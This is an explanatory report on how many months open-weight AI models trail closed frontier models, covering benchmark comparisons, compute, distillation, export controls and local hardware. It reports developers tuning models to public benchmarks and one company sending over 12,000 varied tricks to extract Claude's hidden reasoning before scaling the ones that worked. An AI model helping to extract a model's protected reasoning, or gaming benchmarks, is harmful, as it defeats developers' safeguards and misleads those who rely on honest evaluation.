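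AISI, a government testing body, estimates the lag by finding the closed model that an open one most resembles. It gave models 70 short cybersecurity tasks, with five attempts at each, and also had them attack simulated company networks. On the short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 (June 2026) performed like Claude Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. AISI gives the second comparison less weight because it has only a few such networks. It had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025, so the gap on its tests has shrunk.

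In a broad set of tests, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), AISI's American counterpart, placed DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI's later *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 was similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and similar in cyber ability to Opus 4.6. The cyber result agrees with AISI's result on short tasks.

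Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page that collects its work on the subject, gives two narrower estimates. On an index of cyber skills, GLM-5.3 scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. On a spatial reasoning test that uses photos of half-built IKEA furniture, open models trailed by about seven months.

| Date | Source | Measure | Method | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
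| Oct 2025 | Epoch AI | Epoch Capabilities Index | Daily average, Jan 2023 to Oct 2025 | 3 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | Epoch Capabilities Index | Daily average, Jan to May 2026, lenient rule | 4 months (6 with the strict rule) |
| May 2026 | CAISI | Nine benchmarks in five fields | DeepSeek V4 Pro against the closed frontier | 8 months |
| July 2026 | CAISI | Benchmarks in four fields | Closest closed match to GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
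| July 2026 | AISI | Cyber tasks and simulated networks | Closest closed match to GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| Sept 2026 | Mozilla | METR time horizons | Fitted exponential curves | 4.4 months |
| Sept 2026 | Epoch AI | Furniture assembly | Open against closed scores | About 7 months |
| Oct 2026 | Epoch AI | Cyber skills | GLM-5.3 against the closed frontier | 6 to 7 months |
| Dec 2026 | Raschka | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | First closed model to match Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 days a month later |

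The estimates range from two to eight months. That is wide for anyone planning around a particular date, but narrow compared with the disagreements about when frontier models will reach expert level. The estimates are all for the best open models, most of which are far too big to run on a home computer.

### Public and private tests

Much of the spread comes from differences between the tests. Anyone can read a public benchmark's questions, so a developer can train a model on them or on close imitations. According to *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), developers usually do this by building practice environments that closely mimic the benchmark's tasks and training the model in them. The score then rises faster than the model's general ability. A private benchmark keeps its questions secret, which makes such training much harder.

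CAISI's report on DeepSeek V4 Pro is the clearest single case. In the results DeepSeek chose to publish, the model was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. In CAISI's tests, it was level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI had chosen its benchmarks in advance, so it did not pick the ones where the model did badly.

Individual test scores are more informative than the overall result. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions, V4 Pro scored 90% and Opus 4.6 91%. V4 Pro was slightly ahead on three public sets of competition mathematics. But on PortBench, a private CAISI test in which models rewrite programs in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and Opus 4.6 60%. On the non-public version of ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, V4 Pro scored 46% and Opus 4.6 63%.

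On CAISI's overall scale, V4 Pro scores 800, Opus 4.6 scores 999 and GPT-5.5 scores 1,260. Every 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so if V4 Pro has a 50% chance of solving a task, Opus 4.6 should have about a 76% chance and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

Other benchmarks fit this pattern. In a set of 17, open models in 2026 trailed by 8 to 10 months on the eight private benchmarks and by 4 to 6 months on the nine public ones. The lag on both kinds was shortest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has grown since. The newsletter Interconnects also says open models are very far behind on ARC-AGI-2 and WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning problems. It suggests that the leading Chinese developers focus slightly more on benchmarks than American developers of closed models do, because they want to look like they are always close behind, but it says this doesn't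 explain all their success.

Tuning may not explain the whole difference. V4 Pro also did badly on CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of hacking challenges that CAISI built from a public platform, scoring an estimated 32% against 46% for Opus 4.6. On most of the tests where V4 Pro kept up, the best models already score above 90%, which leaves little room for a better model to score higher. Private benchmarks tend to be newer and harder, so some of the extra lag on them would appear even without tuning.

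The way testers run private benchmarks can bias the comparison too. Some testers run open models through an outside hosting company to keep their questions from the developer, and a faulty setup there can lower the scores. Testers have to send their questions to a closed model's developer, which makes those tests a little less private. Both problems would make open models look further behind than they are. CAISI avoided the hosting problem by running V4 Pro on hardware it controlled and checking that it could reproduce DeepSeek's own GPQA-Diamond result. The eight-month gap it found is therefore unlikely to be the result of a technical fault.

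The gap also varies with the kind of work. Mozilla reports that Kimi K3 entered a public ranking for building web pages in first place and trailed OpenAI's best model by half a point on tasks in a computer terminal. On professional knowledge work, Claude Fable 5 led K3 by 92 Elo points, a lead that means winning about 63% of head-to-head comparisons. The largest difference was in finding several facts scattered through a text of a million tokens (roughly 750,000 words), where Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 41%. Companies that sell the models ran most of these tests.

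Estimates for Kimi K3 alone range from slightly ahead of the frontier to half a year behind it. Cloutier and colleagues scored it above Fable 5 on their own mix of tests, though they still preferred Fable for their daily work. Raschka estimates that it is 95 days behind. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well below the newest closed models. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in the simulated network attack, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. On 41 tasks that involved exploiting flaws in a web browser, it never gained full control of the target, while the best models did so on about 20.

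Those cyber results also illustrate a limitation of every estimate in the table, which is that a lag can be measured only once an open model has caught up. When Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 appeared in April 2026, AISI saw one of the largest jumps in cyber ability since it began testing. Its figure of four to seven months is how long open developers took to match older models, and AISI warns that it doesn't predict whether they will match that jump as quickly. If some gaps take much longer to close than others, an average over closed gaps will understate the lag until the slow ones close.

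There is little evidence on how far open models trail in scientific help. In CAISI's report, GLM-5.2 came within nine percentage points of every closed model on two public science tests, GPQA-Diamond and the olympiad part of FrontierScience. But scores on GPQA-Diamond are close to the ceiling, and CAISI left out FrontierScience's research problems. Developers can't prepare a model for real research by using a published list of problems, so the longer lags on private tests are probably a better guide to how far open models trail there.

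### Models that the companies keep to themselves

All these lags start from the day a closed model became publicly available. Companies often have a model for months before releasing it. Cloutier and colleagues note that OpenAI released GPT-4 218 days after it finished training the model. They calculate that 114 days passed between the end of training for Anthropic's Mythos and the release of the related Fable model, assuming training ended in mid-February 2026.

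Open models are therefore further behind the best models inside the companies than behind the best public ones. With a delay like that of Mythos, an open model three months behind the public frontier would be almost seven months behind the private one. Epoch AI and Raschka both list unreleased models as a reason their figures may be too low.

A frontier forecast built on public scores already includes the delay between developing a closed model and releasing it, because each model enters the trend on its release date. A forecast based on a company's internal results doesn't, so the estimated wait for open models has to include that delay. The delay can also change. If closed companies start holding back their strongest models for safety reasons while open developers keep releasing theirs, the public lag could fall to zero even though the closed companies' internal models are still ahead.

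Open developers also have delays, though usually shorter ones, judging by public dates. Moonshot made Kimi K3 available through its own service on 16 July 2026 and planned to release the weights by 27 July. An estimate of the lag could use either date, so it is worth checking which.

### Does the gap move in cycles?

Cloutier and colleagues think plotting one continuous trend is a mistake. They divide the history of language models into eras of early scaling, reasoning models and, at present, agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with software tools. At the start of each era, a closed company finds a new method and takes the lead. Others then work out the method and catch up. Because benchmarks become outdated, the team chose a different set for each era and scored every model relative to the era's best.

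Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the time open models take to catch up with closed ones halves with each era. At the start of the early-scaling era, Llama 2 scored 39.9 and GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7, and no open model passed GPT-3.5 Turbo until Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. In the reasoning era, DeepSeek's R1 started 12.1 points behind OpenAI's o1, and an updated R1 caught up in May 2025, 8.5 months after o1-preview opened the era. In the agent era, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months.

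Three eras is a very small sample, and the halving depends on which model marks the start of the agent era. Cloutier and colleagues chose Opus 4.5 because users found it reliable, but GPT-5.2, released 17 days later, scored higher on their tests. GLM-5.2 was the first open model to pass GPT-5.2, six months after GPT-5.2's release. Measured from GPT-5.2, the lag fell from 8.5 months to six, well short of a halving.

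Open developers took either 4.3 or 8.5 months to catch up with the first reasoning models, again depending on the benchmarks. By Raschka's measure, the original R1 of January 2025 had already matched a closed model released 130 days earlier, when o1-preview came out. The original R1 also scores above o1-preview on Epoch AI's index, at 139.9 against 136.0.

An open model can match the first closed model of an era and still trail the frontier. When the updated R1 came out, OpenAI had already released o3, which scores 147.3 on Epoch AI's index, compared with 142.2 for the new R1.

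The general idea of cycles still seems sound, and it fits what happened to Epoch AI's trend when reasoning models arrived. But it complicates this argument, because the lag would then depend on how models reach expert-level scientific help. If they get there by extending known methods, open developers may follow within a few months, as they have lately. If it takes a new kind of training, the first closed model to provide that help would start a new cycle, and open models would trail by the longer lag typical of that stage.

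### A forecast for 3 December 2026

Dborin (2026), a founder of the AI company Doubleword, extrapolated the lag in *Prediction* in June 2026, using the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, the company's headline score. The lag had been shrinking since about the summer of 2024, and a straight line fitted to it would reach zero on 3 December 2026. The forecast seems partly tongue-in-cheek, since it advises readers to cash in their pensions and fly to a remote island.

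This calculation was a joke, but Dborin followed it with a serious analysis, repeating it for each of the 18 benchmarks for which Artificial Analysis publishes results. The average lag stayed almost constant at just under five months. Much of the improvement had come from coding, where open models went from 15 months behind to one or two. On most of the other tests, the lag had grown somewhat.

If coding was one of the 18 and its lag fell by about 13.5 months, the other 17 lags must have risen by about 0.8 months each on average to keep the overall average flat. A headline index weighted towards coding would therefore show open models catching up quickly, while an equally weighted average of the same company's tests would show no change.

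The lag in coding has fallen from 15 months to one or two, so it can't shrink much further unless open models take the lead. A straight line fitted to that decline eventually drops below zero, just as one fitted to rising percentage scores eventually passes 100%.

On 1 September, halfway through the wait, Mozilla recorded that closed models still held the top four places on the same headline index, with the best open model three points behind the leader. Raschka later published a reading for 3 December itself, in which Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368. Closed models had first reached K3.1 Pro's level 93 days earlier.

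Raschka used the Progress Index rather than the Intelligence Index, whose component tests change between versions, so this is not a strict test of Dborin's line. Still, 93 days is about three months, which is closer to the flat average than to zero. On 4 November, just after the weights of K3.1 Pro came out, the lag was 64 days, and the falling line would have looked like the better forecast.

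## What lets open developers catch up

Open models stay within months of the frontier even though several of the companies behind them have about a tenth of the leaders' computing power, or compute. According to Epoch AI's essay *Keeping up with the GPTs* (Anson Ho, 2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai combined, and OpenAI spent even more. The United States as a whole has a smaller lead over China, with about 74% of the world's high-end AI compute to China's 14%, according to an October 2025 Federal Reserve analysis cited by Just Security.

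Much of the explanation is arithmetic. By Amodei's 2023 figures, the product of chip numbers, chip speed and algorithmic efficiency was growing between almost sixfold and twentyfold a year. Suppose this product grows G-fold a year for everyone, and a follower always has k times less of it than the leader. The follower then reaches any level the leader has reached after a delay of

lag in years = ln k / ln G

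With a tenfold disadvantage (k = 10), the lag is between 9 and 16 months. It is this short because the field is growing so fast, and doubling the disadvantage adds only three to five months. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, offers a similar explanation as a guess in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (2026). He suggests that performance rises only with the logarithm of compute, so the leaders' much greater resources give them a fairly small lead.

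Most measured lags are four to eight months, shorter than the formula predicts. A lag of six months corresponds to a k between 2.4 and 4.5, which leaves a factor of roughly two to four to explain. The formula also assumes that the follower's methods are as good as the leader's, which needs explaining too. Ho considers three ways for a company with little compute to keep up: inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods, or training on the outputs of the leaders' models.

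### Inventing and copying methods

A follower could pass the leader only by inventing new methods, because the other two ways of catching up depend on learning from someone ahead. A shortage of chips encourages such invention. Fortune (2026) reports that Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, told the World Economic Forum, "We knew we didn't have the luxury to simply scale up compute." Moonshot said Kimi K3's new design and training recipe made it about 2.5 times as efficient as its predecessor. DeepSeek invented MLA, which cuts the memory a model needs for long texts, and GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) that needs less computing power.

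Ho still expects the leaders to invent faster. AI companies use most of their compute for experiments, so those with more compute can test more ideas. Some methods, such as the transformer, the design behind modern language models, also save more compute on larger training runs. The leaders also pay better, with early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earning about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for prices. Reasoning models, the largest recent saving in compute, came from OpenAI. The leaders can also read about any invention a follower publishes.

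Copying relies on knowledge that companies get from one another through papers, gossip and staff who change employers. Sometimes it is enough to know that something can be done. Ho gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team that knew only the outline of its design built a rival, RoseTTAFold, within seven months. RoseTTAFold scored about 80% on a measure of accuracy, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2, and by Ho's rough estimate it used half as much compute.

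Reasoning models spread about as quickly. DeepSeek released R1 four months after OpenAI's o1-preview. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, compared with a very speculative 4 × 10²⁵ for o1. Ho has heard that Anthropic reproduced the method in about two weeks.

Even if a developer trying to catch up fully understood a leading model's methods on the day of its release, it would still need perhaps three months for a new training run, while the leaders continued to advance. MiniMax and Z.ai use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, which suggests that they aren't copying finished training recipes.

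Ho doubts that copying makes up for a tenfold compute gap, partly because ideas flow in both directions. That seems right, but copying still shortens the lag by keeping the followers' methods roughly level with the leaders'. If the followers had to do without a method that made training three times as efficient, k would rise from 10 to 30, and the lag given by the formula would grow from 9–16 months to 14–24. Lambert adds that many Chinese developers build on one another's published work, so when one works out a method, the others can soon use it.

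### How distillation works

Ho finds the third way, distillation, the most convincing. A developer sends many questions and tasks to a stronger model, the teacher, saves the answers, preferably with the reasoning, and trains a weaker model, the student, to produce similar text. Strictly speaking, distillation means training on the probabilities the teacher gives to every possible next word, which contain more information than the text alone, but a company that distils a rival's model usually gets only the text. The teacher can also grade the student's work or write practice tasks for it. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes both uses.

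Distillation saves compute because the student doesn't have to find good solutions by trial and error. DeepSeek demonstrated this by distilling its R1 model into several of Alibaba's small Qwen2.5 models, using about 800,000 examples (roughly 4 billion tokens of text). The table gives the distilled models' scores on AIME (a hard mathematics competition for school students), MATH (a set of mostly easier competition problems) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions).

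| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Active parameters are the weights a model uses for each token. R1 has 671 billion weights in total, so even the largest student is about a twentieth of its size.

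MATH scores appear to hold up best, partly because R1's score is so close to the maximum. The 32-billion-parameter student gets twice as many MATH problems wrong as R1, and the 1.5-billion-parameter student gets six times as many wrong.

Raw GPQA scores understate how much the smaller students lose, because each question has four possible answers and guessing alone earns 25%. Counting only the points above 25%, the 32-billion student keeps 80% of R1's GPQA score, the 7-billion student 52% and the smallest 19%. On AIME, where guessing hardly helps, the same three models keep 91%, 70% and 36%. Performance on the science questions therefore falls sooner than performance on hard mathematics, which is a problem for anyone hoping for a small scientific assistant. One plausible reason is that facts take up room in the weights, whereas a way of reasoning can be reused on many problems. Ho notes that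 OpenAI's small "mini" models also tend to be worse at recalling knowledge.

How much compute distillation saves depends heavily on the test. For models distilled from R1, Ho finds that it saves several-fold in pre-training compute on GPQA and several orders of magnitude on MATH. Ho is suspicious of both figures because they differ so much, and so looks at broader evidence. Olmo 3, from the American research institute Ai2, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training text, though distillation was only one part of its recipe. OpenAI's mini models may have several times fewer weights than the models OpenAI distilled them from, yet people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. Ho tentatively concludes that distillation can save several-fold in compute across a broad range of skills, but probably not tenfold.

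That is roughly the factor of two to four that the lag formula doesn't explain. The match is loose because both numbers are rough, and because the Olmo 3 figure is based on the amount of text and the GPT-5-mini figure on the number of weights.

Some evidence suggests that Ho's estimate is too low. The MATH result suggests that savings on a narrow skill can far exceed tenfold, and R1 came close to o1 on some benchmarks with perhaps a tenth of the compute, although distillation may have had little to do with that. Other reasons suggest the estimate is too high. Ho says developers may tune distilled models to particular benchmarks, which would inflate the apparent saving. Lambert thinks distillation matters less as reinforcement learning grows, because a model then learns more from its own attempts than from a teacher's answers. A follower has to build the practice environments and pay for those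 attempts itself.

Distillation helps followers more than leaders, because leaders have no stronger teacher to learn from. Followers can be American as well as Chinese. Fortune reports that Thinking Machines, an American company, used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its Inkling model.

### Accusations of large-scale distillation

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

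In a letter to US lawmakers that Lawfare describes, Anthropic attributed 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June to operators affiliated with Alibaba. By September it had counted over 151 million from Alibaba between May and July, according to its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). Each request from Alibaba's system included a fixed instruction that made Claude write out its reasoning before answering, and Anthropic says the transcripts helped to train three versions of Qwen. At its peak the campaign collected nearly 3 million exchanges a day. At that rate, it would take less than seven hours to gather 800,000 examples, as many as DeepSeek used to train the smaller models it distilled from R1. Since the data can be collected so quickly, most of the delay must come from the training that follows.

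Three US security agencies went further in September, claiming that distillation is the core of the Chinese companies' development strategy and that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 (Caixin Global, 2026). Fable 5 came out in June and K3 on 16 July. If the agencies are right, Moonshot used the best closed model's outputs to train an open one within about six weeks of the closed model's release.

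China's foreign ministry told the US to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears", according to the Associated Press (*China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*, 2026). DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to the news agency. Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese company SenseTime, told the state-run Global Times that the whole industry uses distillation and that Anthropic was trying to "kick away the ladder" (Chen and Zhang, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, 2026).

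Anthropic calls distillation a legitimate method and says that leading companies routinely distil their own models. It objects to distillation that uses fake accounts and breaks terms of service. In July, Nvidia's chief executive published a letter urging policymakers to keep ordinary distillation separate from unauthorised copying, according to Caixin Global. Meta, Microsoft, Dell and the model-sharing company Hugging Face co-signed it.

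Anthropic is well placed to count requests to its own service, but the counts don't measure how much the student models improved. Measuring that would require training the same model with and without Claude's outputs. Anthropic says its own experiments produced "significant uplift" from fewer exchanges than the companies took, but this is hard to weigh without knowing the size of the gain. Anthropic also competes with these companies and cites their distillation as a reason for tighter export controls.

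Outside evidence for the distillation accusations is thin. Some analysts compare the characteristic phrases of different models, and their results suggest that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on Gemini's. Ho isn't sure how much weight to give this, having also heard suggestions that Anthropic's models may have learned from DeepSeek's. The Decoder takes Kimi K3's poor results at exploiting software flaws as support for the accusations. Those results would make sense if K3 had learned from Fable, whose safeguards block most harmful cyber work. But Anthropic reports that distillation can help a student model gain dangerous cyber and biological skills even when its exchanges with the teacher model contain little about either. If so, K3's weakness at hacking is poor evidence of where it got its other skills.

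### Decisions that could lengthen the lag

Companies also change their minds about whether to publish weights. Alibaba releases most of its models openly but has kept its best ones closed since mid-2024, Ho notes. In 2024 Meta's Mark Zuckerberg published an essay called "Open Source AI is the Path Forward". By early 2026 Meta was reportedly planning a closed model, but in August it released a different model, Muse Glimmer, with open weights. Baidu went from closed to open after seeing R1's success. Moonshot has taken a middle course with Kimi K3, whose licence lets people use and modify the model freely but requires certain companies that sell access to it to get a separate agreement, according to TechInformed.

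If the leading open developer closed its models, the lag behind closed models would depend on the next-best open developer. By Raschka's measure, the best American open model was almost four months further behind at release than Kimi K3.1 Pro, so losing every Chinese open model would lengthen the lag by roughly that much. Open models would stop catching up only if every capable developer stopped releasing them.

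The leaders can also make their models harder to distil by limiting who can query them. Anthropic offered Mythos Preview only to selected partners, and has seen no attempts to distil it or Mythos 5. A milder measure is to hide the model's reasoning, but followers find ways around that. One company tried over 12,000 requests, each with a different trick for extracting Claude's reasoning. Most failed, and the company then used the few that worked on a larger scale. If distillation supplies the missing factor of two to four, losing it completely would lengthen a six-month lag to the 9 to 16 months that the formula gives. But withholding a model means turning away paying customers, so a company is unlikely to do it just to prevent distillation.

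In the US, the 2026 debate about restricting open weights has mainly been about safety. The White House's voluntary framework covers certain closed models and reportedly leaves out open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. The non-profit SaferAI tested models on offensive hacking and dual-use biology. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos concludes that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, replies that defenders need open models too, and that his company used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during a breach. Papadatos thinks this overstates the benefit, because a hospital can't change its tactics in a week the way a criminal gang can.

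Even if Papadatos persuaded the US government to ban the release of weights, the ban would directly bind only American developers, and the leading open models are Chinese. China's own rules could matter more. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that in October China proposed to ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and to restrict tools that find software vulnerabilities. If Chinese regulators treated published weights as exports, those rules could directly affect the best open models, though only their cyber skills.

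Export controls on chips affect every skill. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper in favour of stricter controls, cites an estimate that the Chinese chipmaker Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Chinese companies get around the controls by smuggling chips in and renting others abroad. Prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Renting is easier, because US law covers the sale of chips but not their remote use. The House of Representatives passed a bill to cover remote use in January 2026, by 369 votes to 22, but the Senate had not passed it by May.

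Anthropic argues that closing these loopholes and stopping distillation could give the US a lead of 12 to 24 months. It cites a study estimating that the US would have about an 11-fold advantage in compute under stricter controls. With the lag formula, an 11-fold gap gives a lead of 10 to 17 months, so the lower half of Anthropic's range looks plausible. A two-year lead would require a gap of at least 32-fold, unless followers also lost access to new methods.

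Ho guesses that the overall compute gap has stayed about the same so far, which would explain why the lag has too, and doubts that the gap will narrow much in the next two or three years. It could well widen, since American companies are building enormous data centres and can use more AI in their own research. But these forecasts are about Chinese developers. If an American company with plenty of chips published its best model, the lag for open models could shrink even as China fell further behind.

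### Slowing one ability while the rest spread

A developer can also hold back a single skill. Moonshot announced the open model Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, it is Kimi K3 with much more post-training, the stage that follows initial training on huge amounts of text. Moonshot removed cyber-related material from the training text and the reinforcement-learning environments but kept general coding. AsiaOne reports that Moonshot's stated aim was to avoid releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

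Moonshot says it cut the hacking skills of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and it also trained a version without the cuts, which makes their effect unusually easy to isolate. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the uncut version solved 90.5% of the tasks on Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, while the released model solved 81%. Coding ability kept spreading to open developers. K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%.

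The cuts doubled K3.1 Pro's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. But Kimi K3 had failed 66.7% of the tasks, so K3.1 Pro kept most of its improvement. In log-odds, the cuts erased about 27% of the progress that the uncut version made over K3. K3.1 Pro came out 99 days after K3, so at that pace the cuts set hacking ability back by about four weeks.

The effect may be this small because finding flaws in programs draws on the same skills as writing programs. Moonshot also started from K3, so the cuts could not undo what K3 had already learned. Filtering the data from the start of training might do more, especially for a skill that depends on specialised facts and overlaps less with the rest of what a model learns. Parts of biology may be like that, and a developer could try to leave them out of an otherwise good scientific assistant.

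Other developers would have to leave them out too. According to Moonshot, DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same hacking test, so anyone who finds K3.1 Pro too weak can download V4.1-Flash instead.

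## How a capability comes to fit on a personal computer

Hardly anyone can run V4.1-Flash at home, even though it is available for anyone to download. It has 552 billion weights and uses only 16 billion of them for each token, according to Artificial Analysis' *Nanbeige has released Nanbeige4.3-33B scoring 20 on the Intelligence Index* (2026). Although 16 billion weights would fit on a good gaming card, the next token may use a different 16 billion, so the computer has to keep the whole model in memory to run it at full speed.

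### The memory calculation

A graphics card works fastest when everything it needs is in its own memory. Epoch AI estimates how much memory a model takes up with a simple sum:

memory = weights + working cache + overhead

Epoch AI counts 0.54 bytes for each weight. This assumes quantization, which means storing the weights with fewer bits, in this case about four instead of the usual 16. The working cache holds intermediate results for the text so far, so that the model doesn't have to recompute them for every new token. Epoch AI allows 6.6 GiB for it, enough for about 8,000 tokens (some 6,000 words), and another 2 GiB for the software. (A GiB, or gibibyte, is about 1.07 gigabytes.)

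Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card has 24 gigabytes of memory, or 22.4 GiB. Subtracting the cache and the overhead leaves 13.8 GiB, or 14.8 billion bytes, which can hold about 27 billion weights at 0.54 bytes each. The same calculation for the newer RTX 5090, which has 32 gigabytes, gives 42 billion weights. Epoch AI's estimate for that card is about 40 billion.

The leading open-weight models are far larger than these ceilings allow. Amazon Ergo has 1.1 trillion weights, according to Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026). At 0.54 bytes each, the weights take up 594 gigabytes and would fill 19 RTX 5090s, not counting a cache. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, according to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), and would fill 48.

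*Are local LLMs worth it?* (Hegghammer, 2026) estimates that a machine for running the largest open models would cost £30,000 to £40,000. Hegghammer, an academic who has experimented with local models for two years, has a more typical enthusiast's machine. Its two used RTX 3090 cards cost £1,500 and have 48 gigabytes of memory between them, enough by Epoch AI's formula to hold a model of about 70 billion weights. The strongest model Hegghammer can run on them at a decent speed is Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B, which has 27 billion.

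For a capability of Ergo or Kimi K3 to run on a single RTX 5090, it has to fit in a model 27 to 70 times smaller. Something like this has happened before. GPT-4 had an estimated 1.8 trillion weights. In June 2024 Google released Gemma 2, with 27 billion, and in Epoch AI's data it scored 36% on GPQA-Diamond, compared with 31% for the June 2023 version of GPT-4. People who compared the two models' answers also slightly preferred Gemma's. Within a year, a model with a 67th of the weights had matched GPT-4, at least on these two measures.

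### How far local models trail

In August 2025, Epoch AI measured how far local models lag behind frontier models. It looked for the best open models that would fit on the top gaming card of the time, with a limit of 28 billion weights for the RTX 4090 and 40 billion for the RTX 5090. On each of four measures, it fitted a straight line to the scores of the record-setting local models and another to those of frontier models. The lag is the average distance in time between the two lines.

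| Measure | What it consists of | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 7.4 months |
| MMLU-Pro | Exam questions in many subjects | 7.3 months |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | A combination of benchmarks | 6.3 months |
| LM Arena | People's votes between two models' answers | 12.4 months |

In one example, the lag was about seven months. OpenAI's o1 scored 75% on GPQA-Diamond and 52 on the Artificial Analysis index in December 2024. In July 2025, the South Korean company LG released EXAONE 4.0, a model with 32 billion weights that scored 74% and 51.

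The best open models of any size were then about three months behind the frontier on Epoch AI's index. Fitting on one card therefore seems to have added another three to nine months to the lag, although this comparison mixes different measures.

The first three lags in the table don't independently confirm one another, because the Artificial Analysis index included both GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro. All three could also be too short if developers tuned small models to these tests, as Epoch AI suspects. It is harder to tune a model to strangers' votes than to exam questions, so the 12-month figure, which is based on votes, may be closer to the lag users notice.

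A model that lags by a year can still be fairly close in quality. In August 2025, GPT-5 led the best local model by 79 Elo points on LM Arena, so people would choose GPT-5's answer about 61% of the time. Local models were gaining 125 points a year and the frontier 80, so if both rates held, the gap would close in about 21 months, in the spring of 2027. Linear extrapolations like this are not very reliable, as shown by the forecast that open models would catch up on 3 December 2026.

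Measurements from 2026 are more scattered. Epoch AI gives a score of 144.9 on its capabilities index to Qwen 3.5 Flash, the hosted version of an open model with 35 billion weights, released in February 2026. The first closed model to score at least as high was o3, with 147.1 in Epoch AI's table of frontier models. It was released in April 2025, about ten months earlier. Under the same strict rule, open models of any size trailed by an average of six months in early 2026, so fitting on one card added roughly four months to the lag. This estimate rests on one model, and a different local model might have done better.

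Individual test results are available for late 2026. Artificial Analysis tested Qwen3.8 27B, from August, and Nanbeige4.3-33B, which the research team of a Chinese recruitment platform released in November. Both fit on an RTX 5090. Amazon (2026) published scores for larger models on the same tests when it announced Ergo, taking some of those scores from public leaderboards.

| Test | Qwen3.8 27B (local) | Nanbeige4.3-33B (local) | GPT-5.5 (closed, April 2026) | Kimi K3.1 Pro (open) | Claude Opus 5.5 (closed) |
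|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutomationBench-AA (automating office work) | 48% | 53% | 47% | 73% | 70% |
| AA-Briefcase (professional tasks, Elo) | 1391 | 1162 | 1135 | 1672 | 1797 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (work in a computer terminal) | 6% | 30% | 13% | 63% | 65% |

On AutomationBench-AA, Qwen3.8 27B did as well as a leading closed model that was only about four months older. This result probably makes local models look better than they are. The tests are new, and developers train each generation of models for the kinds of tasks in demand at the time, so a later model has an advantage over an earlier one that is unrelated to size.

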